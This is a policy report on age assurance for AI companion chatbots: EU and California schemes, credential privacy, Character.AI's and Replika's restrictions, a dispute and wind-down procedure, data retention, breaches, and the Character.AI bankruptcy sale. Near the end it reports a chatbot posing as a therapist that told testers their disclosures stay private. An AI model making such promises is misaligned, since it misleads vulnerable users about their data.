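The technical specifications do not require zero-knowledge proofs either. *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, points out that apps and services "SHOULD" support these proofs, which in technical standards means they may leave them out, while issuers "SHALL" support batches of tokens, which is compulsory. The specifications also do not require issuers to store permanent records about each proof, but EDRi wants them to forbid it.

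Member states can also build their own apps, and several don't intend to follow the Commission's specifications. Denmark's app contains proprietary code, so outsiders can't fully examine it. A companion service operating across Europe may therefore receive proofs of very different quality, and a user's privacy could depend on which country issued the proof.

The Commission wants EU countries to make the EU's age verification app available by the end of 2026, on its own or inside their national wallets (European Commission, *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app*, 2026). In September it proposed a ban on social media for children under 13, enforced through the app (CNA, *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work*, 2026). The proposal, the EU KIDS Act, would also extend age checks to AI services (Burt, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*,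 2026). If it passes in that form, companion apps that now seem to fall outside the Digital Services Act could come under European age rules.

California has chosen a device-based system. Under AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, a parent will be able to set up a child's phone or computer to send apps one of four signals: under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, or at least 18. The signal doesn't identify the user, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's new companion law makes this signal the starting point for operators that choose to determine ages.

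Dana's phone would send only "at least 18", so the chatbot's operator would learn almost nothing new about her. But that age bracket depends on the age someone enters when setting up the device. This is still self-declaration, but it is better done on the device, where a parent can enter the age and a child can't change it separately for each app. A 15-year-old who sets up their own phone with a false birth date will still pass as an adult.

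In August 2026, the legislature passed AB 1856, which would exempt open-source operating systems from the age-signal duty. The vote was 39–0 in the Senate and 69–0 in the Assembly, but the bill still needed the governor's signature, CyberInsider reported. Lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to impose duties on browsers and websites, according to ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026). EFF had opposed that plan because it would have required every website to ask for users' ages. Without those duties, a companion used through a browser isn't guaranteed to receive a signal.

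Companion services have made little use of tokens. Of the six chatbot services compared earlier, only JanitorAI lists a reusable proof from a previous check as an option. A reusable proof saves people from sending a document to each site, but it isn't private unless it is also unlinkable, because a proof that carried the same identifier everywhere would make people easier to track.

### Sharing, selling and relaying proofs

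Unlinkability makes cheating harder to catch. If nobody can connect two proofs, nobody can tell that 500 of them came from the same wallet. An adult could sell proofs to teenagers without the issuer or the services noticing.

The scheme Bellovin favours discourages people from sharing credentials, because anyone who obtains the private key to a subcredential can work out the key to the primary credential. This deterrent works only if the primary credential is valuable. People won't lend a credential that opens their bank account, but many won't mind lending one that only shows they are over 18. Designers can strengthen the deterrent by giving the primary credential other uses, but Bellovin warns that this creates pressure for "mission creep". A more valuable credential also gives more power to whoever can cancel it.

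Companion accounts are slightly protected against sharing because few adults would lend a teenager an account that contains their own intimate conversations, but an adult could verify a new account for the teenager instead. Bellovin foresees people using their own certificates to set up logins and giving the passwords to minors, possibly for a fee, and so warns against letting sites check a certificate only once.

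The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, makes a similar recommendation. AVPA (2026) argues that repeated checks reduce sharing, that most children lack the means to buy credentials online, and that no safeguard achieves perfect compliance. Wallets make repeated checks easier. Dana could confirm a monthly request with a tap and reveal nothing further, whereas a monthly passport scan would be intolerable. Repeated checks wouldn't stop a relay attack, though, because an adult's genuine device responds each time.

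### Collusion between the issuer and the service

Batches of tokens protect Dana only while the issuer and the chatbot's operator keep their records apart. According to EDRi, the hashes, public keys, signatures and timestamps in each token could link those records. Even a zero-knowledge system can leak identifying information through internet addresses or the app's servers. The EU blueprint recommends that the same body issue the proofs and provide the app.

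EFF argues that zero-knowledge systems create a constant link back to the body that verified the user. This criticism fits numbered tokens better than properly built zero-knowledge credentials, which are designed to break that link. But it is fair for the systems available today. Legal guarantees of unlinkability are also weaker than the mathematical ones. EU rules on digital wallets require unlinkability where a service has no need to identify the user, but EDRi says the Commission is weakening this to a requirement to "hinder" linking.

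Bellovin prefers a technical guarantee to a regulatory one because a promise not to compare records can fail through a breach, a court order or a change of policy. If the records contain nothing to compare, none of those events exposes Dana's name, although her chats might still reveal it.

### Dependence on Apple and Google

In a device-based system, the proof of age is controlled by whoever controls the operating system. Lueks and colleagues warn that Apple, Google and Meta could become brokers of age information, and might use the new data each check generates, such as when it took place, for profiling or advertising. Small and open-source systems may struggle to meet rules written for large companies, and California's proposed exemption addresses this problem.

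Tech Policy Press quotes the Commission as saying its app works on any device, but according to the French article *L'application européenne de vérification d'âge sur les RS oblige tout le monde*, every user needs Android or iOS. AVPA replies that privacy technology doesn't inherently depend on the big phone makers, since wallets can run in a browser. Browser wallets make sense for companion services that people use on a computer, but the operator then has to trust whatever software the browser is running.

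### People without documents

Bellovin thinks the most serious problem is the difficulty of getting a first credential. He imagines Chris, an older person who doesn't drive and lives with an adult child in rural America. Chris may have to order a birth certificate from another state, gather other paperwork, and persuade the child to drive 80 kilometres or more to a government office. Chris would also have to tell the child why. Bellovin's example concerns pornography, but it also applies to a lonely widower who wants to talk to a romantic chatbot. People who rely on library computers have nowhere safe to keep a credential even if they can get one.

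These obstacles apply to any check that starts with documents, as Bellovin acknowledges. They are a reason not to require documents, and they count against passport uploads as much as against private proofs. A checking firm could instead estimate Dana's age from her face once and issue a token based on the result. Lueks and colleagues recommend combining credentials with estimation as well as with documents. The token would be only as accurate as the face scan, but a person without a passport could get one.

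KGI's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) concludes that no single source of evidence is enough, because each is either inaccurate or unavailable to some people. Many of the most private designs are among the least available, so the report recommends letting users choose a more private option where they have one. AVPA likewise proposes several methods, with a professional's confirmation of the user's age as a fallback. A companion user who relies on that fallback might have to tell a doctor or lawyer about the chatbot, unless the confirmation leads to a general-purpose token.

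### Reuse for other restrictions

A wallet that can prove age can also prove other attributes. Lueks and colleagues see no technical way to limit such a system to age, and they note that governments could use attributes such as legal residence, gender and nationality to exclude people. EDRi reports that Belgium is considering requiring people to supply their legal identity to use social media, and that Austria is considering the same for video platforms. A government could also revoke a person's primary credential, and Bellovin notes that someone out of favour with an authoritarian state could then lose access to social media and much else at once.

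An age signal from a phone is harder to misuse than a full digital identity wallet because it carries only an age bracket. Lawmakers could expand the signal, but they would have to do so openly, by changing what every device sends. This is an argument for keeping proof of age for chatbots separate from the wallet that holds a person's passport.

### The scientists' letter and the industry's reply

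In early 2026, more than 400 security and privacy researchers signed a joint statement against large-scale age assurance. According to AVPA's summary, they argue that age checks are easy to bypass, push users towards unregulated sites and require a global trust infrastructure that doesn't exist, and they want deployment paused until scientists agree on the benefits. Informatics Europe, which represents computer science departments, published a letter urging policymakers to focus on the sources of harm rather than users' identities. In TechRadar's *The EU's age verification app has a privacy problem*, Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel calls the objections to the EU's project "much more fundamental than a bug in an app".

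AVPA responds that the scientists judge age assurance by its worst designs. It says that properly built systems create no new identity databases, that most minors use mainstream services and find the alternatives disappointing, and that waiting for unanimity leaves children exposed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Internet, No One Knows You're a Dog* (2025) also argues that current technology can verify age securely and privately.

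Both sides are partly right, because one is describing what is technically possible and the other what people can use. Bellovin, a skeptic, agrees that the technical problem is close to solved. His *Anonymous age verification* (2026) repeats that zero-knowledge proofs make anonymous checks possible for people who can supply suitable evidence to an identity provider. But AVPA defends designs that even the EU had not made available to ordinary users by the time EFF examined its app. Dana has to use the system that exists, so an operator can't justify a check by pointing to a private design it doesn't offer.

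The industry has a stronger case against the proposed pause. Lawmakers routinely act before scientists agree, and requiring an age check for some features, such as explicit roleplay, would take much less evidence than banning all companions. The scientists' point about unregulated sites also applies to any effective restriction, whether or not it protects privacy.

### How Lueks and colleagues rank the methods

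The assessment by Lueks and colleagues ends with an order of preference based on the balance between effectiveness and side effects:

1. Parental controls on the child's own device, which send no identity data to anyone.
2. Device-based checks, in which the phone estimates the user's age or reads an identity document and tells the service only whether the user is old enough.
3. Credentials in a wallet, with zero-knowledge proofs or equally strong privacy guarantees.

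They advise against online checks by outside firms. The only online method they accept is age inference by a platform that already holds the data.

They rank parental controls ahead of credentials, even though credentials give a service better assurance, because every method can fail in the same ways. A teenager with a VPN or a helpful adult gets past an intrusive check as easily as a gentle one, so they prefer slightly less reliable systems with far fewer side effects. They concede that people who weigh children's protection and freedom differently may reach other conclusions.

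The VPN part of this argument is weaker for some companion services because it assumes that a service checks ages only in certain countries, as JanitorAI does. If a service checked everyone, teenagers would gain nothing from a VPN, and a stronger method would then protect more children. Parental controls also have a poor record. Lueks and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of parents fully used the controls on their children's phones, and an internal Meta study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents in which supervision tools had little effect on compulsive use.

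Lueks and colleagues argue that parental controls alone aren't enough where criminal law forbids giving certain material to minors, as it often does with pornography. They treat credentials as the minimum in those cases, because parental controls give the service no assurance that anyone has assessed the user's age. On companion platforms, credentials fit explicit roleplay, while parental controls and device signals fit ordinary friendly conversation. Credentials also suit people who use companions on a desktop computer, since Lueks and colleagues regard wallets as the only mechanism that works reliably on both desktops and phones.

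They want lawmakers to write the necessary properties into the rules instead of asking for "privacy by design", which a platform could claim to satisfy by collecting passport uploads under a careful privacy notice. The rules would require selective disclosure, both kinds of unlinkability, user control over documents and face images, and published protocols that outsiders can audit. In March 2026 they judged that the EU's mini-wallet, then in trials in five countries, did not guarantee unlinkability.

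An operator that needs a check before such credentials are widely available will probably have to use an outside firm, despite their advice. It can reduce the privacy risk by choosing a firm that serves many kinds of website, so that appearing in its records reveals little about a person, and by sending the request from a general age-check page that doesn't name the chatbot. It should accept only an "over 18" result, which would also meet New York's option of keeping the user anonymous to the operator. It should add wallet proofs as an alternative as soon as users can get them, so that Dana can stop relying on the firm's discretion.

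## Handling wrong results and existing relationships

Checks on existing accounts can do more harm than checks at sign-up. An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor has to convince the company that it is wrong, and a user of any age may lose a companion they have talked to for years. Character.AI and Replika have both caused this kind of loss, though Character.AI gave users several weeks' notice and Replika gave none.

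### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having "open-ended" chats by 25 November. Until then, it would limit minors to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over the following weeks (Fortune, 2025). It promised to replace chat with tools for making videos, stories and streams with the characters. Minors would still be able to read their earlier chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The Australian regulator eSafety reports that the ban began on the planned date.

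To enforce the ban, the company had to find minors who had entered a false date of birth, so it built its own model for predicting age. The model considers which characters a user chats with, along with other data from the site and third parties, according to a Verge report reproduced in Techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. The chief executive told the New York Times that the model also analyses users' chats, according to Futurism's *Scratch That*. The company ran the model on existing users as well as new ones, and automatically moved anyone the model flagged to the version for teenagers.

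Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company combined this model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service. If these were not enough, it could use facial recognition and government ID, according to TechBriefly's *character ai to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025).

This order spares most adults from showing a document, but it starts with weak evidence, because an adult's taste in characters can lead the model to estimate their age wrongly. Azam, Karim and Das found Reddit users complaining of mistaken age flags on companion platforms. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users in China said a service had put them in its "minor mode" without explanation. Complaints like these show that people experience such errors, but not how many adults Character.AI misclassified.

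The evidence on what happened to the teenagers is also thin. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes the platform's enforcement as weak and says that young people still gain access. It calls its evidence anecdotal and points to the characters and funny conversations that young people share on TikTok, but these posts don't prove that the people who shared them can still chat.

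The closest evidence on teenagers who lost access comes from the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected. Some users wanted time to adjust and something to replace what they were losing. The posts cover several platforms and don't follow anyone over time, so they can't show whether teenagers who lost access to Character.AI slept better, saw more of their friends or moved to another chatbot.

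Child safety advocates praised Character.AI's under-18 ban when the company announced it, while others questioned the age check and whether the ban would address the wider harms of chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Researchers could test the ban's effects by comparing users who were just under 18 in November 2025 with users who were just over, since the two groups would be alike in most ways except that the younger group lost access.

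### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

The better evidence on sudden loss comes from a change that affected all of a service's users, most of them presumably adults. After the Garante's order of 3 February 2023, which cited the risk to minors, Replika's developer strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide. Subscribers had been paying $19.99 a month for features that included a romantic relationship. When they tried to start a sexual scene, the companion replied "let's change the subject". The company had given no notice, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), and users did not know why the companion had changed or how long the change would last. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, the company let anyone who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version.

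De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used the episode as a natural experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. They gathered 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. They then used software to classify the tone of each post and compared posts from before and after 3 February.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
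| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose from about a quarter of all posts to 38%. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the rise.

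The mental health figures are weaker than they look. The researchers counted posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone", which people also use casually. When they read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned the writer's own struggles, though 32 of those blamed changes to Replika. *Alignment Is Not Enough* presents the fivefold rise as causal evidence, but De Freitas and colleagues say this comparison cannot establish cause.

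The evidence of grief is stronger. Of 100 posts the software classified as sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 of them described losing it altogether. Forum moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

To test causation, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected them, and others read that it had not changed. Half of each group also read that they could return to the earlier version. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale of 0 to 100.

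| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |

When the companion had turned cold, the option to get it back reduced mourning by about a quarter, but mourning was still far higher than among people whose companion had not changed. Among people whose companion was unchanged, the same option doubled mourning, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference. An operator that checks only flagged accounts would therefore do better to tell only those users how to get a companion back than to message everyone.

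### How far the Replika case applies to age checks

Adults wrongly restricted by an age check can prove their age and get everything back, a remedy Replika's users lacked for seven weeks. The Replika findings apply most directly to adults who can't or won't supply proof. They also apply to adults whom a service moves to its teenage version, where the companion remains but is no longer affectionate. That companion is close to the cold one in the experiment, so an operator should expect some of these users to feel rejected.

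The results probably overstate the average user's grief, because they come from committed users and from imagined losses. In another survey by the same researchers, 120 Replika users from the app's official forums rated how much they would expect to mourn the companion at 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. These participants were about 52 years old on average, so their answers are weak evidence about a 15-year-old, who might become attached more quickly or recover sooner.

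Grief also doesn't show that a relationship was good for someone. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists a companion's vulnerability to being discontinued among the traits that can harm its users. By that reasoning, the distress of Replika's users is equally a reason to check age before a child becomes attached and to end existing relationships carefully.

The rules that China published in draft in December 2025 took effect in final form on 15 July 2026. They prohibit virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors and require an appeal channel for users whom a provider identifies as minors. They don't ban such relationships for adults, but several large chatbot providers withdrew user-made companions from everyone around the time the rules took effect. Yuan and colleagues don't claim that the rules forced the providers to do this.

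Providers that withdrew companions gave users very different terms.

| Service | What users lost | Notice | Access to old chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic roleplay, for everyone | None | Unaffected |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | Open-ended chat, for minors | 27 days, with a shrinking daily limit | Minors can still read them |
| Doubao, July 2026 | User-made companions, for everyone | 12 days | Until 15 October |
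| Qianwen, July 2026 | User-made companions, for everyone | Public by 4 July, for a shutdown on 15 July | Ended with the companions |

Yuan and colleagues analysed 89 posts about these changes on the Chinese social network RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Many users copied their chats and tried to rebuild the companion on another service. One user found that the rebuilt companion still conversed naturally and knew details from their earlier conversations. Another found its manner changed, and felt as if they were losing a lover a second time.

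One commenter on a public forum would have accepted verification, or a reasonable charge, if it had let established relationships continue. This is a single comment, but it suggests that some attached adults would much rather prove their age than lose their companion. For them, a well-run check is better than an operator withdrawing the feature from everyone.

### A procedure for disputes and endings

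According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), people whose companions end through model updates, safety interventions or shutdowns report grief comparable to losing a person, yet no platform has designed these endings deliberately. The cases above suggest a procedure, but its time limits are judgements, since none of these studies compared shorter and longer periods.

Suppose Dana, the 34-year-old from the previous section, has had a companion for two years when the service's model flags her as a likely minor.

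1. The company gives notice before it enforces anything. It writes to Dana two weeks ahead, by email and in the app, and explains what will change, when, why, and how she can reverse it. Replika's users had to guess all this. Yuan and colleagues advise companies to say separately what will happen to conversation, memory and old chats, and to distinguish what the law requires from what the company has chosen. The explanation should come from the company and not from the companion, since users took the companion's own refusals as rejection.

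2. The company offers a second method before it asks for ID. Dana can use a card she already pays with, her bank, a face estimate or an age token. The flag is only a prediction, and an independent method will clear most adults. It also matters because an attached user may feel unable to refuse a demand for a passport.

3. Dana keeps limited access while the dispute lasts. She can use the version for teenagers and read her old chats, and the company saves the companion's memory so that it can restore it intact. If she pays for features she can't use, the company stops charging her. A minor gains nothing by disputing a flag on these terms, so the company doesn't have to treat every appeal as a trick.

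4. A person reviews the case by a deadline, such as seven days after Dana appeals. The same model would probably repeat its mistake on the same evidence. The reviewer should see the reasons for the flag and Dana's reply, but not her conversations, or the company's error would also cost her the privacy of two years of chats. Someone without documents could point to other evidence, such as a long record of payments from their own credit card.

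5. If Dana can't prove her age or decides not to, the relationship winds down over two to four weeks. The company shortens the daily limit in steps, as Character.AI did, and the companion does not plead with her to stay. *"Death" of a Chatbot* recommends a similar "sunset mode", according to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*. A minor who is already attached gets the same wind-down, without any sexual content.

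6. The company offers a readable copy of the chats, and keeps them available to read for a few months after the relationship ends. Users can then decide later what to do with them. When one RedNote user had no computer on which to rebuild a companion, another advised saving the records first. The company should make clear that a copy won't bring the same companion back. It should also let users download the file themselves instead of emailing it, because a relative might open it.

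7. The company includes crisis contacts in the first notice and again at the last conversation. On the Replika forums, volunteer moderators did this for the company. Character.AI's notice of its bankruptcy in October 2026, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), does link to support resources. Because many people ignore such links, the operator should also keep its detection of suicidal users running until the account closes.

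Each step addresses a problem seen in a real case. One RedNote user seeking a refund found that the contact channel no longer existed, so billing and appeals need to stay available after the companion is gone. Character.AI kept old chats readable but gave minors no similar access to the companion itself.

The cost of human review depends on how well the earlier steps work. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flags 27,000 of a service's 900,000 adults. If all of them tried a face estimate and 12.6% didn't pass, as with Regula's software at a pass mark of 25, about 3,400 would need another method. If half of those used a bank or card, 1,700 would be left for a reviewer. At 15 minutes a case, that is 425 hours, or about eleven weeks' work for one person. The true figure would probably be higher, since adults wrongly flagged as teenagers are likely to be young and to look young. This is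 a serious expense for a company the size of Nomi, which has seven staff, though a smaller service would also have fewer cases.

The law limits what an operator can offer in steps 1, 3 and 5. In New York, Dana's limited access could not include romance or long-term memory. A tool for reading old chats would probably be lawful, since it generates nothing new. Once it took effect, the GUARD Act's freeze on existing accounts would rule out both limited access and a wind-down.

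### The objection that a grace period exposes minors

Supporters of strict rules can object that a company which believes a user is 14 should not let the relationship continue for another month. If the product is dangerous, it remains just as dangerous throughout the grace period. The delay also gives a teenager time to borrow an adult's login or copy the character to a service with fewer safeguards. If the child came to harm during those weeks, a company that knew the child's age would struggle to justify to the parents why it kept the chat open.

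The objection to grace periods is decisive for some features. No minor needs time to get used to losing sexual roleplay, so it should stop as soon as the company has good reason to think the user is a child. Messages that play on a user's guilt should stop then too, if the service still sends them. A child who signs up on the day a rule begins has no relationship to wind down, so needs no grace period. A service without a working crisis protocol shouldn't offer a grace period to any minor.

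These exclusions leave only friendly conversation within a time limit, which exposes a child to much less than the original product did. Character.AI's initial limit of two hours a day would have allowed at most 54 hours of chat over the 27 days, and the real maximum was lower because the limit shrank during that time. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* mentions reports of teenagers who used the service for as long as seven hours a day, which would have come to 189 hours over the same period. For the heaviest users, the limit cut exposure by more than 70% even during the grace period.

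Hours of use are a poor measure of the worst risk, because a single conversation could harm a suicidal teenager. But ending the relationship overnight could also be dangerous for that teenager, who may have no one else to talk to. None of the research described here compares sudden with gradual withdrawal, so it can't show which is safer. A short wind-down, with crisis detection running and human contacts shown on screen, seems more cautious, but a regulator could reasonably disagree.

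The case for delaying a cut-off is stronger when the company only suspects that someone is a minor. A check can stop more adults than minors, so cutting people off immediately on suspicion could mainly affect adults, whom the rule isn't meant to cover.

The wind-down should be shorter for younger children. For a 10-year-old, it should last days rather than weeks, and a parent should normally know about it. A 17-year-old a few months from adulthood has a better claim to the full period, and to having the company save the companion until their 18th birthday if the law allows it.

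Lawmakers can settle part of the dispute by delaying enforcement after a rule passes. In New York, operators' only grace period is the nine weeks between the governor's signature and the start of the ban, and a company that first tells users on 31 December will give them one day's notice.

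## Storing, deleting and transferring the data

Companies that check ages may hold sensitive evidence of who their users are as well as the users' conversations. Criminals can steal both, and a company in financial trouble can try to sell them. With private credentials, the companion service would have no identity evidence to store, but until users can get them, most operators will have to decide what to keep.

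### What a check leaves behind

A document check by an outside firm creates records at two companies and sometimes at a third.

| Record | Who usually holds it | Use after the check | What a leak reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document image | Checking firm | Settling disputes | Name, birth date, document number, photograph |
| Selfie and face template | Checking firm | Recognising the same face later | A face, which the user can't change |
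| Result | Companion service | Unlocking features | That an account belongs to an adult |
| Log of times, internet addresses and reference numbers | Both | Finding faults and fraud | Which account belongs to which document |
| Copies in backups and support tickets | Both, and any support contractor | Usually none | Whatever the original contained |

A face template is a string of numbers that matching software calculates from a picture of a face. Facial age estimation doesn't need one, because it doesn't compare the face with another.

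The log can do the most damage, even though it looks harmless. Suppose the checking firm files Dana's passport as case 88213, and the chatbot's operator records the same number beside her nickname. Neither file alone links her name to her chats, but anyone who obtains both can easily match them by that number.

Firms that check identity documents have some good reasons to keep copies. A firm that keeps no records can't detect a forger using one fake passport to open twenty accounts. But it can keep details of the documents it has judged to be forged and delete its copies of genuine ones.

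### Deleting the evidence and still proving the check

New York requires operators to immediately delete the information they collect for a check. Its attorney general may later ask them to show that they carried out the check, but they can't use a deleted passport image as proof.

The best argument for keeping images is that they can serve as evidence in disputes. If a 13-year-old gets in with a parent's passport and comes to harm, the stored image would help the operator show that the child had deceived it. But the operator would have to store documents from every adult it checks to prepare for that rare case. The images would also be of little use to a regulator judging whether the system works. Regulators can learn more by asking for measured error rates, or by having teenagers, with their parents' consent, try to pass the check.

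A record of five items would be enough for most purposes:

- the service's own account number
- the result, such as "over 18"
- the type of method, such as card, face estimate or document
- the month of the check
- the version of the rules in force, such as "pass mark 25, card as second check"

It leaves out the name, birth date, estimated age, document number, internet address and any reference number that the checking firm also holds.

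An operator could still invent such records, so the checking firm should separately report how many people pass each month. If the firm passed 12,400 people in March and the service marked 12,400 accounts as adult that month, the totals match. If the service marked 20,000, a regulator has reason to investigate. The totals don't identify anyone, except perhaps on a service where only one or two people pass each month. They wouldn't expose an operator that gave the right number of passes to the wrong accounts, so regulators should also test the check itself.

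For failed attempts, the service needs only a counter to limit retries, which it can delete after a month. In the dispute over the parent's passport, the service's record would show that a document check took place but not whose document the child used. This would hurt the operator, but less than a leak of every user's passport would.

### What breaches have exposed

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder had broken into the systems of an outside company that handled its customer support. Discord said the ID photos of about 70,000 users may have leaked, and rejected much higher figures from people trying to extort money from it. The support company had the photos because it reviewed appeals about age. Reviewers of age appeals need a separate system that deletes evidence as soon as a case closes, because ordinary support software is designed to keep everything.

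Tea, a US app on which women share warnings about men they have dated, had two data leaks in July 2025. The first included about 13,000 selfies and identity documents that women had submitted to prove who they were, although Tea had told users it would delete verification photos. The second exposed more than 1.1 million private messages, some about abortion and infidelity.

Companion services have had leaks of their own, and therapy offers the nearest precedent for a leak that includes names.

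| Service | What leaked | Scale | What identified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muah.AI, sexual roleplay (2024) | Prompts describing users' fantasies | 1.9 million email addresses | Email addresses |
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, AI companions (2025) | Chats, pictures and videos | More than 43 million messages from over 400,000 users | Internet addresses and device numbers |
| Vastaamo, Finnish psychotherapy (2020) | Therapists' notes | About 33,000 patients | Names and national identity numbers |

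Cybernews, which found the Chattee and GiMe leak, reported no names or email addresses in it. A stranger could read the messages but would have to work harder to find out who wrote them. At Vastaamo, the thief could write to patients directly and demanded €200 in bitcoin from each, threatening to publish their notes. These three breaches aren't a controlled comparison, and the Vastaamo thief may have been unusually ruthless. But a blackmailer needs to know both a secret and whose it is, and an ID linked to the chats identifies the person who wrote them.

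Keeping the two collections at separate companies lowers the risk that both are exposed. If each company had a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, and leaks happened independently, a single company holding both collections would have about an 18% chance of exposing them together over ten years. With separate companies, the chance that both leak would be about 3%, and a thief would still need some way to match the files. If the checking firm deletes its images at once, a leak there would expose almost nothing.

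### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it deals with its debts and sells assets under court supervision. Character Technologies' chief executive, Colin Adams, cited legal costs, difficulty making a profit and potential investors' concern about lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). Adams also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

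Disney offered $20 million to license some of the technology, but its offer excluded users' data. The app, brand, AI models and chats needed another buyer.

#### The promise to users

Users had reasons to think their chats would stay private. Character.AI's privacy policy said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", as quoted in the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). According to Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026), when two consumer groups tested a chatbot that posed as a therapist, it replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". A chatbot can produce such a sentence whatever the company's practice is, but a distressed user may well believe it.

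Under US bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy says it won't transfer customers' personal information, a court can approve a sale that breaks this promise only after a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court, has been appointed. The court must also find that nobody has shown the sale would violate other laws. A sale that is consistent with the policy doesn't need an ombudsman.

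Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman, according to Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). On 30 October Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider one but did not insist. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) reports that by 18 November the court had ordered one, and the US Trustee had chosen Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, to review any sale involving accounts, chats or AI assets.

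#### The states' objection

On 14 October, before the court acted, 39 states and the District of Columbia listed nine conditions for any buyer, including effective age checks and a ban on training models on chats beyond what users had agreed to (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The standard contract that Character.ai drew up for bidders in November included none of the nine (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

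On 14 November the company named its opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million and had existed for one day. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the signed contract contains promises from Character.AI about privacy consents, age assurance and minors, but that they expire when the sale closes. The contract also makes the deal depend on a court order that lets the chats move without users' further consent and frees the buyer from liability for earlier conversations.

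By 20 November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who filed a formal objection. They pointed out that the sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address, and with a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. The company had created those scores itself, so a buyer would also get data from its safety system. If an operator stores estimates of its users' ages, a sale would likely include those too.

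The attorneys general also objected that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the data on without telling anyone. They asked the court to reject the terms and argued that any sale must leave out children's chats and other sensitive data.

Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, calling the information commercially sensitive (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

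#### The auction

On 2 December Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International reports that about $24.7 million of that is cash. A rival, Immersive Holdings, will get the platform if the deal falls through.

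The company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says Smirks and Pangs will continue to run the platform, and chats will move so users can keep their characters and histories. It also says that under-18 users' accounts and any associated data will not transfer.

As of 5 December, Judge Shannon had not ruled and was due to hear the case on 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

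The company has a good argument for moving the chats of people who still use the service, because deleting them could cause the kind of grief that followed Replika's changes in 2023. That argument doesn't apply to people who have stopped using it. Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users worldwide and more than 21 million accounts in the United States alone. Even if every monthly user were American and had one account, about 9 million US accounts would be idle, and their owners gain nothing when a new company receives their old conversations.

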